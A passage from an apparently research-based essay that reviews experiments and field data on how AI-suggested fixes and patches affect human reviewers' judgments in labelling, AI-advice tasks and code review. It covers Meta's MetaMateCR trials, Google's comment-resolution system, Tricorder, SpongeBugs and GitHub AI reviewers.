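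Staying close to the draft made the results somewhat worse. The fifth student compared the finished versions without knowing where they came from, and preferred the one based on a person's draft in 57% to 64% of the disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of label. The student preferred the parser-based version in the other 40% or so, so a machine's answer that a reviewer leaves unchanged may be just as good as what the reviewer would have written.

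The risk was greater when only one parser had given the label. If a reviewer approved a label that differed from both the other parser's label and the human-based version, the judge preferred the human-based label 74% to 85% of the time. If both parsers had given the approved label, the judge preferred the human-based one only 52% to 58% of the time. Berzak and colleagues therefore propose that people review the labels on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch.

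A similar rule for AI review would show a suggested fix only when several models had proposed it. That would not remove every shared error. Even when the parsers agreed, the judge preferred the human-based choice of which word another word depends on in 58% of disagreements, which is unlikely to be chance. Language models trained on similar data may also share mistakes, and several could propose the same harmless edit for a spurious flag.

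A 1993 experiment by Marcus and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion. People who corrected a program's part-of-speech labels worked faster, agreed with each other more often and produced better labels than people who started from scratch. When Berzak and colleagues had a second person check the labels made from scratch, the advantage in quality disappeared. So correcting a machine's draft may produce better labels than one person working from scratch, but worse labels than having a second person check that work.

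In the 1993 experiment, two reviewers agreed on 96.5% of labels when they edited the program's output and on 92.8% when they worked from scratch. This difference is also hard to interpret, because some of it could have come from both reviewers starting with the same draft, as may have happened with the Michigan teaching assistants.

Because the reviewers were well trained and had to approve each line, anchoring is a more likely explanation for these results than rubber-stamping. But the results don't show whether a suggested fix would also make people believe that a flaw exists, because every word in the labeling task needed some label, whereas a spurious flag needs no fix.

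### When rejecting an answer takes more work

Beck and colleagues varied how much work people had to do after rejecting an AI's answer. They recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and had to decide whether the figure was correct. Scope 3 covers indirect emissions from a company's suppliers, customers and other activities outside its own operations.

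The researchers wrote the answers themselves, without AI, so that they could control the errors. They imitated errors that language models had made on similar tables. Experts had already established the correct values.

The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 2 design, meaning that it varied three conditions with two options each, for eight combinations in all:

- **Correction:** Participants who rejected an answer either had to enter the correct value or could simply mark the answer as wrong.
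- **Early quality:** The AI's first three answers were either all correct or all wrong.
- **Bonus:** Half of the participants could win an extra £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, which had four wrong answers and three correct ones. They called accepting a wrong answer *undercorrection* and rejecting a correct one *overcorrection*.

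Having to enter the correct value made participants accept more wrong answers (undercorrection) and reject fewer correct ones (overcorrection). Both differences were statistically significant. The extra work did not make participants less accurate overall. They judged 68% of the answers correctly, compared with 66% for those who did not have to enter the value.

The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how the two kinds of error changed. With four wrong answers and three correct ones, the relation is:

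```
gain in accuracy = (3 × fall in overcorrection
                    − 4 × rise in undercorrection) / 7
```

For accuracy to rise by two percentage points, overcorrection must have fallen by about five points even if undercorrection had not changed, and by about nine if undercorrection rose by, for example, three. These estimates are approximate because the published accuracy figures are rounded. The gain is also uncertain, because Beck and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy after adjusting for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time on the task.

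There are two plausible reasons for the drop in overcorrection. Some people may have accepted correct answers just to avoid typing a number. Others may have looked for a better value, failed to find one and realised that the AI was right.

The extra step in the experiment is similar to writing a repair. If a reviewing tool required anyone who confirms a flag to write the correction, some reviewers might dismiss real flags to avoid the work. A ready-made fix would remove that reason, but it would also make spurious flags easier to confirm, and reviewers would lose the chance to notice that a flag is wrong while writing the correction. This is an inference from what happened when Beck and colleagues made corrections compulsory, as they did not test ready-made fixes.

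The inference applies better to authors than to raters, because a rater who only records a verdict never has to write a fix. A suggested fix saves the rater effort only if it makes the flaw easier to understand.

When the extra work of correcting answers discourages people from reporting errors, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the answers and another correct those the first group rejected. In AI review, the people who confirm or reject flags would then never have to write repairs. This would require more people, and the first group would lose whatever they might have learned by trying to write a repair.

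The other two conditions made no meaningful difference. People treated later answers much the same whether the first three they saw were correct or wrong. This counts against the worry that a few excellent early patches would make reviewers careless, although ten tables may be too few for habits to form. The bonus did not improve accuracy either. It may have been too small, or the participants may already have been doing their best.

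The type of error mattered much more than any of the three conditions. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for which figures count. A suggested fix may help with these errors if it shows which rule applies. A replacement number alone probably would not, because someone who doesn't understand the rule can't tell which of the two numbers is right.

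People with more favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong answers, while sceptics were more accurate overall even though they rejected more correct answers. Part of the sceptics' advantage may come from the fact that four of the seven scored answers were wrong, so leaning towards rejection helped accuracy. With a tool whose suggestions were right nine times out of ten, the same scepticism could lower a reviewer's accuracy.

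### Deciding first, waiting and asking for the answer

Survey researchers' experience with dependent verification suggests that a checker should look at the work before seeing someone else's result. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two others with AI advice. They call such designs *cognitive forcing functions*, features that prompt people to think when they make a decision.

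The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and proposed four replacements for the one it rated highest in carbohydrates, with figures for flavour and carbohydrate reduction.

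Like a flag with suggested fixes, this advice identifies one part of the meal as the problem and suggests what to replace it with. On a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient that needed replacing and suggested replacements for another that was already low in carbohydrates. Those cases resemble spurious flags with fixes, except that every meal did have an ingredient to replace, so participants never had to conclude that nothing was wrong.

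Some participants worked without AI, and others saw the advice immediately, in some cases with a statement of the AI's confidence. The three forcing designs worked as follows:

- **Decide first:** Participants made their choice alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** Participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.
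- **On request:** Participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace, which corresponds to judging the flag. It groups the two designs that showed the advice immediately, and separately the three forcing designs, because differences within each group were not significant.

| Design | Correct ingredient, all questions | Correct ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
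|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, immediate advice reduced the share of correct choices from 49% to 8%. The forcing designs recovered less than half of that loss. People still followed the wrong advice about half the time, even though many of them would probably have chosen correctly on their own.

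Overall accuracy was almost the same with immediate advice and with the forcing designs, so people must have used correct advice slightly less often when they had to stop and think. The averages imply that when the AI was right, they chose the correct ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% with immediate advice. By the earlier signal detection formulas, d′ rises from about 0.22 with immediate advice to 0.49 with the forcing designs, and c moves from about −0.47 to −0.20. The forcing designs therefore seem to have made people less inclined to accept advice and better at telling good advice from bad. These are rough estimates from group averages, and even the higher d′ is low.

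The forcing designs had less effect on the choice of a replacement. When the AI was wrong, 3% of people got both the ingredient and its replacement right with immediate advice, 9% with forcing, and 18% without AI. The share who followed the AI's whole suggestion was 30% with immediate advice and 26% with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance. Forcing might similarly make a reviewer better at questioning a flag but not much better at finding the right repair.

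Waiting 30 seconds for each suggestion would add 20 minutes to a review of 40 flags. Deciding first could take much longer in code review, because the reviewer would have to investigate each flag before seeing the patch. Showing a patch on request adds only a click, and only when the reviewer wants the patch. The experiment found no significant difference between the three designs, which is a reason to try the on-request design first, but it may have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

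Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between effectiveness and satisfaction. People tended to do better on the questions with wrong advice when they trusted and liked the system less. However, the designs did not differ significantly in how much people trusted the system or wanted to use it often. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.91 with immediate advice and 3.72 with forcing, and the wish for frequent use averaged 3.78 and 3.62. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 compared with 2.64, but not as more difficult.

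The benefit also depended partly on the person. Buçinca and colleagues measured *need for cognition*, how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. Forcing helped people at both levels spot the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But only those with a high need for cognition became significantly better at the complete task, with correct answers rising from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the rise from 3% to about 6% could be due to chance. Reviewers who dislike such effort may need a simpler flag or more time, as well as a delay before they see the fix.

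In every design, the AI's choice of ingredient and its proposed replacements appeared together, so the experiment can't show whether delaying the fix while leaving the flag visible would be enough. Meta's collapsed display for reviewers does roughly this by hiding the patch but not the comment.

A stricter version would ask the reviewer to judge the flag before seeing the patch. In the shop example, the reviewer would see `return 0` only after finding out whether unrated products ever reach the function. This could work badly when the flag is confusing, as in the digit-counting example. The reviewer should still be able to change the verdict after seeing the patch, as participants could in the decide-first design. If the tool kept both verdicts, it would show how often patches changed reviewers' minds, and a later check of the flags could show whether the new verdicts were more accurate.

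## Meta's randomised trial of AI patches in code review

In two randomised trials in late 2024, Maddila and colleagues compared Meta engineers' everyday code reviews with and without AI patches. Reviewers saw the patches immediately in the first trial, but had to open them in the second.

In these trials, human reviewers found the flaws and commented on them, and a model then wrote a patch to address each comment. The trials can't show whether a patch persuades a reviewer to accept an AI's flag, because the reviewers had already decided that the code should change. They do show how much work a patch adds for a reviewer who is not supposed to write the fix.

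### From a comment to a patch

An engineer at Meta submits a change to the code, colleagues comment on particular lines, and the author revises the change until a reviewer accepts it. Meta's system, MetaMateCR, handles the comments in five steps:

1. GPT-4o decides whether the comment is *actionable*, meaning that it calls for a change to the code. In a test on 240 comments, it recognised 92% of the actionable ones, and 81% of those it called actionable really were.
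2. A model writes a patch that answers the comment.
3. Automatic checks establish whether the patched code builds, passes the tests and satisfies the linters, which are tools that look for likely errors and poor style.
4. The patch appears below the comment if it passes all the checks or if the reviewer explicitly approves it.
5. The author applies the patch with a click, copies it into an editor, or ignores it.

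Reviewers could also endorse a patch, which made it more prominent for the author, or reject it, which collapsed it for everyone. They did not have to do either.

### The two trials

The first trial ran from 17 October to 21 November 2024, and the second ran from the next day until shortly before Christmas. In both, one group had patches written by GPT-4o and the other had none. The table shows how much longer reviews took in the group with patches.

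| Measure | What it includes | Patches visible to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in review | Waiting for a reviewer and active reviewing, but not the author's revisions | 5.5% (p = .029) | 0.42% (p = .86) |
| Active viewing time | The time reviewers spend looking at the change | 6.7% (p far below .001) | 1.24% (p = .66) |
| Total time | Everything from submission until the change is accepted or abandoned | 3.0% (p = .095) | 0.26% (p = .67) |

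The paper's text gives the first trial's increase in active viewing time as 5.5% (p = .029), which looks like an accidental repetition of the figures for time in review. Either way, reviewers spent significantly longer looking at changes when they could see the patches. The increase in total time could be due to chance.

After the first trial, Meta withdrew the system and asked engineers what had happened. Reviewers said they felt obliged to read and check any AI patch before accepting a change. Reviews also took longer when more patches were visible, even if the reviewer neither accepted nor rejected them. By itself, this is weak evidence that patches slow reviews, because a change with many comments gets more patches and probably takes longer to review anyway.

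For the second trial, the designers collapsed the patches for reviewers but left them visible to authors. Reviewers could still open a patch, much as people could request advice in one design of the meal experiment. None of the three measures increased significantly.

This doesn't prove that collapsing the patches solved the problem. Maddila and colleagues do not report the size of the groups or the uncertainty of the estimates, but the p-values allow a rough calculation. A p-value of .66 means that the estimate is about 0.44 standard errors from zero, so for active viewing time in the second trial:

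```
standard error = 1.24 / 0.44 = about 2.8 percentage points
95% interval   = 1.24 ± 1.96 × 2.8 = about −4% to +7%
```

The true effect could have been zero or as large as the increase in the first trial. By the same method, the difference between the two trials is not statistically significant on any of the three measures. Nobody randomly assigned reviewers to visible or collapsed patches at the same time, which would have been the best test of the display. Still, the new design plausibly helped, because reviewers said they had felt obliged to check the patches in front of them, and the new design collapsed those patches.

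### What the extra time means

Meta (2022) explains in an engineering post that it tracks active viewing time because it wanted faster reviews but worried that reviewers would rubber-stamp code and spend less time looking at it. In the first trial, active viewing time rose. On average, reviewers responded to the patches by checking more, which counts against the simple prediction that people will approve AI patches without checking them.

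The average could still hide differences between reviewers, since some may have studied every patch while others stopped reading carefully. Patches may also have taken attention away from the author's code, even though viewing time rose. A 6.7% increase adds one minute to a 15-minute review, so a reviewer who spends two minutes reading patches has one minute less for everything else.

Part of the extra time may have come from how the patches were displayed. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a Google tool that edits code on request. A new display highlighted only the lines that had changed and labelled those that had only moved. It cut the time people spent reviewing the edits by 7% and raised acceptance by 2.2%. Clearer patches might have reduced the burden on Meta's reviewers without hiding anything,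 although the Google experiment did not test whether people noticed more wrong edits.

Meta's trials didn't test that either. They measured time, and a reviewer can spend a long time on a wrong patch and still approve it, as most people did in the repair experiment by Zhang and colleagues. To find out whether the extra minutes were useful, Meta would have had to count the wrong patches and mistaken comments that reviewers caught, or track how many applied patches later caused problems.

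Code authors applied patches for 10.71% of actionable comments in the first trial and 10.53% in the second, so hiding the patches from reviewers made hardly any difference to how many were applied. The reviewers' checking may have had little influence on authors, or it may have changed which patches they applied but not how many.

Reviewers can still inspect a collapsed patch once the author applies it, because it becomes part of a new version of the change. Authors applied only about a fifth of the patches they saw, so a reviewer who waits for the author to decide has far fewer to check.

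### Why the best model's figure was 19.7%

Between December 2024 and March 2025, Meta replaced GPT-4o with two versions of its own Llama model. Engineers had trained the first on 2,900 pairs of comments and patches from Meta's code reviews, and the second on 64,000. Everyone received each new model, so there was no randomised comparison. But Meta kept monitoring review times and found no increase.

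With the second Llama model, 19.7% of actionable comments led to a patch that the author applied. The denominator excludes questions, general advice, and comments on code in languages the system didn't support. It includes actionable comments for which the author never saw a patch, usually because the patch had failed a check. Dividing one published rate by the other gives the share of actionable comments for which the author saw a patch.

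| Model | Actionable comments with a visible patch (calculated) | Visible patches applied | Actionable comments with an applied patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, second trial | 50% | 21.27% | 10.53% |
| Llama, 2,900 examples | 59% | 27.55% | 16.13% |
| Llama, 64,000 examples | 69% | 28.74% | 19.75% |

Of every 1,000 actionable comments, the best model produced a visible patch for about 690, and authors applied about 200 of those. Most of its advantage over the first Llama model came from showing authors more patches. Authors applied almost the same share of the patches they saw from each model, and the small difference could be due to chance.

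These rates are weak evidence of how many patches were correct. On a test set of 206 clear comments, GPT-4o's patch exactly matched the engineer's own edit 59% of the time, yet authors applied only about a fifth of the GPT-4o patches they saw. Comments in everyday reviews may have been harder to address. Some authors may have preferred to make the edit themselves, and Meta's software could fail to count a patch as applied if the author copied it and then renamed a variable.

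An applied patch may also leave the flaw in place. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity below one. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and the code's author adds a check that rejects only negative numbers. The function now rejects −3, and the team may close the comment, but the function still wrongly accepts zero.

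### Google's reviewers see the edit first

Google built a similar system and moved in the opposite direction. *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) describes a first version that showed suggested edits only to the code's author, after the reviewer had sent the comments. The most common complaint during testing came from reviewers who did not want a model to interpret their comments without their approval. They were especially concerned about teaching, because new engineers at Google learn local conventions through code review.

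In the second version, the reviewer sees a suggested edit while typing the comment and can reject the edit. If the reviewer does nothing, the author receives the edit labelled "Reviewed". The table gives the share of eligible comments that reached each stage.

| Stage | Author sees the edit first | Reviewer sees the edit first |
|---|---|---|
| Model was confident enough to suggest an edit | 34.3% | 49.0% |
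| Edit passed the reviewer | – | 33.1% |
| Author applied the edit | 4.9% | 7.5% |

About a third of the edits in the second version did not get past the reviewer, so reviewers were not approving everything. But the system treats silence as approval, so the 33.1% may include edits that reviewers barely looked at, and the label could then give authors false confidence. Google also relied on the reviewers' check when it lowered the share of the model's edits that had to be correct from 50% to 40%. If reviewers don't check carefully, the lower requirement lets more wrong edits reach authors.

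The increase from 4.9% to 7.5% had several possible causes. Google involved reviewers, lowered the required precision, and began to display edits to authors without an extra click. Many suggestions had also arrived after the reviewer had moved on to the next comment, and when Google's engineers made them appear sooner, authors accepted 18% more.

Seeing the edit early can help a reviewer write a better comment. Some reviewers remembered that a suitable library existed but not what it was called, and the edit supplied the name. Others reworded their comments until the model produced the edit they wanted, which probably made the comments clearer for the author too. Seeing the edit early could also anchor the reviewer to the model's suggestion. In one example, the model suggested an edit based on only the words "check" and "null" and the position of the comment, before the reviewer had named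 the variable or explained the problem.

Frömmgen and colleagues do not report how the second version affected reviewers' time. Maddila and colleagues suspect the burden is significant because of what happened in their first trial, but Google's reviewers see the suggested edit while they are still writing the comment, which may make it quicker to check than one they come back to later. Google's claim that the system will save hundreds of thousands of hours a year covers the whole code review process, and the main evidence for it in the paper is the number of edits that code authors applied.

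Meta's rate of 19.7%, compared with Google's 7.5%, doesn't show that Meta's system was better, because Google counts all eligible comments from human reviewers, while Meta counts only those its classifier called actionable. If Google counted only the comments for which its model was confident enough to suggest an edit, its rate would be about 15%. That figure is still only roughly comparable to Meta's, because the two companies select comments in different ways.

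### Showing the fix to the author or the reviewer

For comments written by people, Meta's results support showing the patch to the author first. The author has to make the edit anyway and loses little time by ignoring a poor patch. However, this moves the work of checking the patch to the author rather than removing it. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) observes that an author who works with AI suggestions increasingly becomes a reviewer, and that a suggestion has to be useful enough to justify the time it takes to check.

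There is more reason to show the reviewer the patch when their comment is ambiguous, because only they know what they meant. In both companies' systems, reviewers could compare the patch with what they had intended. Someone judging an AI's flag can't do this, so they might take longer to check the patch than Meta's reviewers did, or give up and trust it.

Working conditions at Meta have also changed since the trials. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one year the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the amount of code in each change roughly doubled. Reviewers now get to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours. People who felt obliged to check every patch in 2024 might not have time today.

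Meta has responded by letting software approve some low-risk changes without a human reviewer. In one check, an AI reviewer must classify every part of a change as safe, and adding defensive code counts as safe. The two lines that handle an empty list in the shop example could count as defensive code, even on the page where they suppress an error the program needs. The change would still have to pass Meta's other checks, including a score for its predicted risk of causing an incident. Engineers have reverted these automatically reviewed changes a third as often as others, but this is partly to be expected because the system selects low-risk changes.

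## Acceptance records and user surveys from code-checking tools

Meta's trials lasted a few weeks each. Programmers have used code-checking tools for much longer, and the records show which warnings they acted on and which suggested fixes they applied. But hardly any of these records include an independent check of whether the warning was right. A high acceptance rate could mean that fixes help people judge warnings, or just that fixes make people more willing to say yes.

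### What Google's buttons count

Google runs its static analysers through a platform called Tricorder, which posts warnings as comments in the company's code review tool. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, describe four links that a comment can carry:

- "Not useful" lets anyone complain about the warning.
- "Please fix" lets a reviewer ask the author to deal with it.
- "Preview fix" opens the suggested fix, if there is one.
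- "Apply fix" lets the author make the change, but only after opening the preview.

The fix stays closed until someone asks to see it, much as Meta's patches did for reviewers in the second trial. Google uses the clicks to calculate a rate for each analyser:

```
not-useful rate = Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix)
```

Google puts an analyser on probation when its rate reaches 10%, and may switch it off if the rate passes 25%. In late 2014, Tricorder's overall rate was about 5%.

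*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that by January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times each day, code authors were applying about 3,000 fixes each day, and "Not useful" was getting 250 clicks each day. Google's book chapter puts the overall rate of effective false positives (flags on which developers took no positive action) at just below 5%. That figure may come from the clicks, since 250 is 4.8% of 5,250, the approximate total of "Please fix" and "Not useful" clicks.

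If so, the measure doesn't match the definition, because a flag that a developer silently ignores is an effective false positive but is not counted. In 2015, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings a day, and people clicked "Please fix" or "Not useful" on fewer than 800 of them. The review tool did not display most of the others, because they concerned lines the author hadn't changed. Google could not measure how many of the rest people saw and ignored. The clicks also miss many repairs, since developers often fixed a problem before the reviewer saw it or made the change in their own editor.

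In the records for Error Prone, a tool that looks for common bugs in Java programs, the number of fix previews closely followed the number of "Please fix" clicks from week to week, while people applied far fewer fixes through the tool. Sadowski and colleagues suggest that code authors often opened the fix to find out what the reviewer wanted them to change. If so, the fix served partly as an explanation, one of the benefits expected in theory. However, it explained the flag to the code author after the reviewer had already endorsed the flag, perhaps without opening the fix.

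Sometimes a clearer warning is enough to resolve confusion without a suggested fix. One Error Prone check warned programmers who passed too many arguments to a function that inserts values into a line of text. The function recognised only one kind of placeholder, `%s`. Programmers who had used other kinds counted their placeholders, found that the number matched, and reported the warning as a mistake about once a week, though it was correct every time. The complaints stopped when Google's engineers reworded the warning to state that the function accepts only `%s`. A suggested fix might also have cleared up the confusion.

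Authors also face social pressure to act on warnings. Reviewers can see when an author has ignored one, and reviewers at Google typically withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment, including the automated ones. An author may therefore apply a fix just to get the change approved, without judging whether the warning is correct.

### The 87% acceptance rate for SpongeBugs

Some tools that offer ready-made fixes have high acceptance rates. *SpongeBugs* (Marcilio, Furia and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that repairs violations of 11 coding rules checked by SonarQube, a popular static analyser. SpongeBugs has a template for each rule and fills it in with the details of the code. Marcilio and colleagues submitted 946 fixes to 12 open-source Java projects. The projects' maintainers accepted 825 of them (87%), 97% of those without modification.

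Developers normally fix only about 9% of the problems that SonarQube reports, according to earlier research that Marcilio and colleagues cite. This figure is not comparable to the 87% figure for suggested fixes, so the difference between them does not show how much adding a fix raises the rate.

One reason is the choice of rules. Marcilio and colleagues began with records of 18 million rule violations in 1,033 projects and looked for the rules whose violations developers fixed most often. From these, they kept rules for which a template could remove the warning without obviously changing what the program did, and dropped those whose repair would affect other files or require a design decision, such as where to store a file's location. Most of the remaining rules concern style and readability. One fix replaces a one-letter string with a single character value, which makes the program slightly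 faster.

The projects were also unusually receptive. Marcilio and colleagues first asked maintainers whether they wanted fixes, and left out one project that declined and two that did not reply in time. The researchers then prepared the changes themselves, so the maintainers only had to review them.

Maintainers also made far fewer than 946 separate decisions, because the fixes arrived in 38 *pull requests* (proposals to change a project's code) averaging about 25 fixes each. They accepted 34 of the pull requests, some after discussion and changes. A maintainer who approves 25 similar edits together may not have judged each flag individually.

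Some decisions had little to do with whether the flag was right. Maintainers refused one fix because the project's tests did not cover the two lines it added. They approved a pull request with 97 fixes but, for a similar reason, did not merge it. In another project, a reviewer saw the point of replacing a piece of text with a named constant but declined because the neighbouring lines would still use plain text, making the code look inconsistent. Maintainers of other projects accepted similar fixes once the neighbouring lines had changed too.

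Marcilio and colleagues found only 17 spurious flags among the tool's suggestions for the 12 projects. But most of the other flags were correct only in that the code broke a rule, which doesn't mean that anyone needed to repair it. One developer described the fixes for one rule as style preferences, but maintainers still accepted many of them.

The tool had no effect on real bugs. Marcilio and colleagues ran it on 438 bugs from Defects4J, the collection that also supplied the bugs for the 2024 repair experiment. SpongeBugs made 675 suggestions and repaired none of the bugs, as its designers had expected. Applying the suggestions caused 17 tests to fail that had previously passed. All 17 failures came from spurious flags for a rule about comparing pieces of text, and a single line of code was responsible for 14 of them. The fix for that line amounts to this:

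```
  // yes, s1 != s2, not !s1.equals(s2)
- if (lastSourceFile != sourceFile)
+ if (!lastSourceFile.equals(sourceFile))
```

In Java, `!=` checks whether two names refer to different objects in the computer's memory, while `equals` compares the text. Beginners often use the first when they need the second, so the patch looks like a standard correction. Here the programmer had chosen `!=` deliberately and left a comment saying so. The new version crashes if `lastSourceFile` is missing. The flag was spurious and the edit harmful, and SonarQube raises the same warning. The project's tests exposed the problem, but a maintainer of a project with weaker tests might have accepted the patch, which would then have counted towards the tool's acceptance rate.

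### How often people adopt AI suggestions

Acceptance rates are much lower for AI reviewers, which comment on a far wider range of problems. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Each began with a person or an AI reviewer commenting on a particular block of code. The data run from 2022 to November 2025, so the newest AI reviewers may do better.

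GitHub lets reviewers attach replacement code that the author can apply directly. Zhong and colleagues counted one of these suggestions as adopted if it met three conditions:

1. A later edit in the same pull request changed the exact line to which the suggestion applied.
2. The new code was more similar to the suggestion than to the original.
3. Nobody reversed the edit, and the project merged the pull request.

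To measure similarity, they treated each piece of code as a set of terms and divided the number of shared terms by the size of the larger set:

```
similarity(A, B) = terms in both A and B / larger of (terms in A, terms in B)
```

Suppose an AI reviewer flags the last line of the shop's rating function and suggests a version that never divides by less than 1. The author retypes it and accidentally enters a 2:

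```
Original:   return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
Suggested:  return sum(ratings) / max(len(ratings), 1)
Committed:  return sum(ratings) / max(len(ratings), 2)
```

If the terms are words and numbers, the committed line shares five of six terms with the suggestion (a similarity of 0.83) and four of six with the original (0.67). The suggestion therefore counts as adopted, even though the committed line gives a product with a single five-star rating an average of 2.5. The method can also miss a suggestion's influence, because it counts the suggestion as rejected if the author reads it and then repairs the flaw on a different line.

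By this measure, developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of the 25,673 human ones. The numbers adopted were almost the same, at roughly 14,600 and 14,500.

The difference in rates does not seem to come from the kinds of problem AI reviewers raise. Developers adopted 16.7% of AI suggestions about defects and 53.7% of human ones. For general code improvements, the rates were 16.8% for AI suggestions and 59.2% for human ones.

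Part of the difference may come from when people choose to write a suggestion. Human reviewers attached replacement code in only 21% of their conversations, while AI reviewers did so in 57%. People often write out the code when the repair is short and obvious, and ask a question when it isn't. Authors may also have stronger reasons to follow human reviewers, who can approve or block their work. Some of the AI suggestions were also wrong.

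Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had discussed but not adopted. They don't state the share of deferred suggestions in their text, but it can be calculated from the other shares.

| Reason | Share | What it implies about the flag |
|---|---|---|
| The suggested code was incorrect or would break the program | 28.7% | Unclear, because the flag may have been right |
| A participant made a different fix | 24.0% | Probably accepted |
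| The change was unnecessary, or the code already handled the problem | 16.4% | Probably rejected |
| A participant claimed to have fixed the problem, but no matching edit exists | 11.2% | Probably accepted |
| A participant preferred another design or style | 10.2% | Unclear |
| A participant planned to deal with it later | About 8.5% | Probably accepted |
| Other | 1.0% | Unclear |

In about 44% of these cases, the developers seem to have agreed there was a problem but did not use the suggested fix. They clearly rejected the flag in only about 16%. The adoption rate for fixes is therefore a poor estimate of how often people accept flags. But the sample may not be typical, because it covers only suggestions that received a reply. About 86% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended after the first comment.

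Zhong and colleagues compared 5,518 AI suggestions with 3,467 human suggestions that developers had adopted. The AI suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines of code each, compared with 0.09 for the human ones. The AI suggestions also slightly increased *cyclomatic complexity*, which counts the separate paths a program can take, while the human ones slightly reduced it.

This would fit the worry that AI reviewers favour extra checks that look prudent. The patch for the shop's function adds two lines and one path whether or not the function can receive an empty list. But a necessary check also adds lines and paths, so the figures don't show that the AI suggestions made the code worse. The average changes were tiny, and suggestions from one tool, Greptile, reduced complexity.

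### Whether projects merge the work

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) measured outcomes for whole pull requests rather than single suggestions. They studied pull requests written by AI coding tools in which reviewers had commented without formally approving the change or asking for revisions. Projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on (127 of 281) and 68% of those that only people had commented on (804 of 1,176).

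The result is weak evidence of how good the reviews were. People may comment on the pull requests they expect to merge and leave the unpromising ones to the automated tools. A good reviewer should also block some pull requests, so a lower merge rate could reflect stricter reviewing.

Chowdhury and colleagues argue that unhelpful comments contributed to the lower rate. For each of the 98 pull requests that had only automated reviews and were closed without merging, they calculated the share of comments that mentioned a serious matter, such as a crash or a security vulnerability. They did this by searching for keywords and checking the matches by hand. In 59 of the 98, the share was 30% or less. But they did not calculate it for merged pull requests, so it isn't clear whether the comments on those were better. The keyword search could also miss useful comments phrased in other ways. The most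 common tool, which appeared in 36 of the 98, was GitHub's security scanner rather than a general AI reviewer.

### Comments with and without code

Comparing comments that contain code with comments that don't would come closer to isolating the effect of a fix. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied more than 22,000 comments from 16 AI review tools in 178 GitHub projects. They used a language model to judge whether developers had addressed each comment, then looked for features that predicted a change. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short, contained a snippet of code, or came from either a tool that comments on specific blocks of code or a review that a developer had requested.

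The link between snippets and changes is consistent with fixes helping people act on flags. But a snippet isn't always a fix, since a comment can also quote the code it criticises. The tools also presented their comments very differently. One tool produced about 88% of the comments in the data and usually attached them to the end of a file's changes, so developers had to work out which lines it meant. A snippet in such a comment may have helped mainly by showing where the problem was.

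Easy flaws create a further difficulty, because an AI reviewer can write a short snippet when the repair is short, and developers are more likely to make short repairs anyway. Suppose a tool raises 1,000 flags, half on flaws that are easy to repair and half on hard ones. Developers act on 60% of the easy flaws and 20% of the hard ones, whether or not a fix is suggested. The tool attaches fixes to 400 of the easy flaws but only 100 of the hard ones.

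| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Flags acted on | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a fix | 400 | 100 | 240 + 20 = 260 | 52% |
| Without a fix | 100 | 400 | 60 + 80 = 140 | 28% |

Developers in this invented example act on flags with fixes almost twice as often as on flags without them, although the fixes have no effect. Researchers can adjust for some differences between comments, but they would need a good measure of how hard each flaw was to repair.

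Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 comments or conversations from each of seven AI reviewers. Most of the tools usually described a flaw and proposed an improvement in the same comment. Cursor's tool offers a rough comparison, because 86.4% of its comments pointed out a weakness without proposing an improvement, compared with 4.6% for AI reviewers overall.

Even so, Cursor's comments led to related code changes at a rate not significantly different from the overall rate for AI reviewers, which was about 31% of the conversations they started. The samples were large enough to show that Claude Code's rate of 22.5% was lower, so they would probably have revealed a similar gap for Cursor. This is some evidence that developers can act on flags without a proposed fix.

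It is still weak evidence, because Cursor's comments differed in other ways. Nearly all of them (99%) concerned defects, compared with 40% of AI reviewers' comments overall. Developers may take defects more seriously, which could have made up for the missing fixes, but they adopted AI suggestions about defects no more often than suggestions about general improvements. The tools may also have been used on different kinds of project.

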